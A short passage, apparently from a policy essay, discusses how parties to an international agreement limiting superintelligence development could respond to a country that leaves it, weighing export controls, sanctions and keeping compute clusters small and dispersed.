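The other members would have to rely on outside pressure against a country with unlocked domestic chips. Aguirre proposes restricting exports of advanced hardware to countries outside the agreement. Leahy and Alfour add sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes, and argue that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. Economic penalties would probably come too late to stop a 12-day run. Keeping clusters small and far apart would still help, because a government that had just left the agreement would need time to move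 or reconnect its chips, even if it ignored the speed cap.
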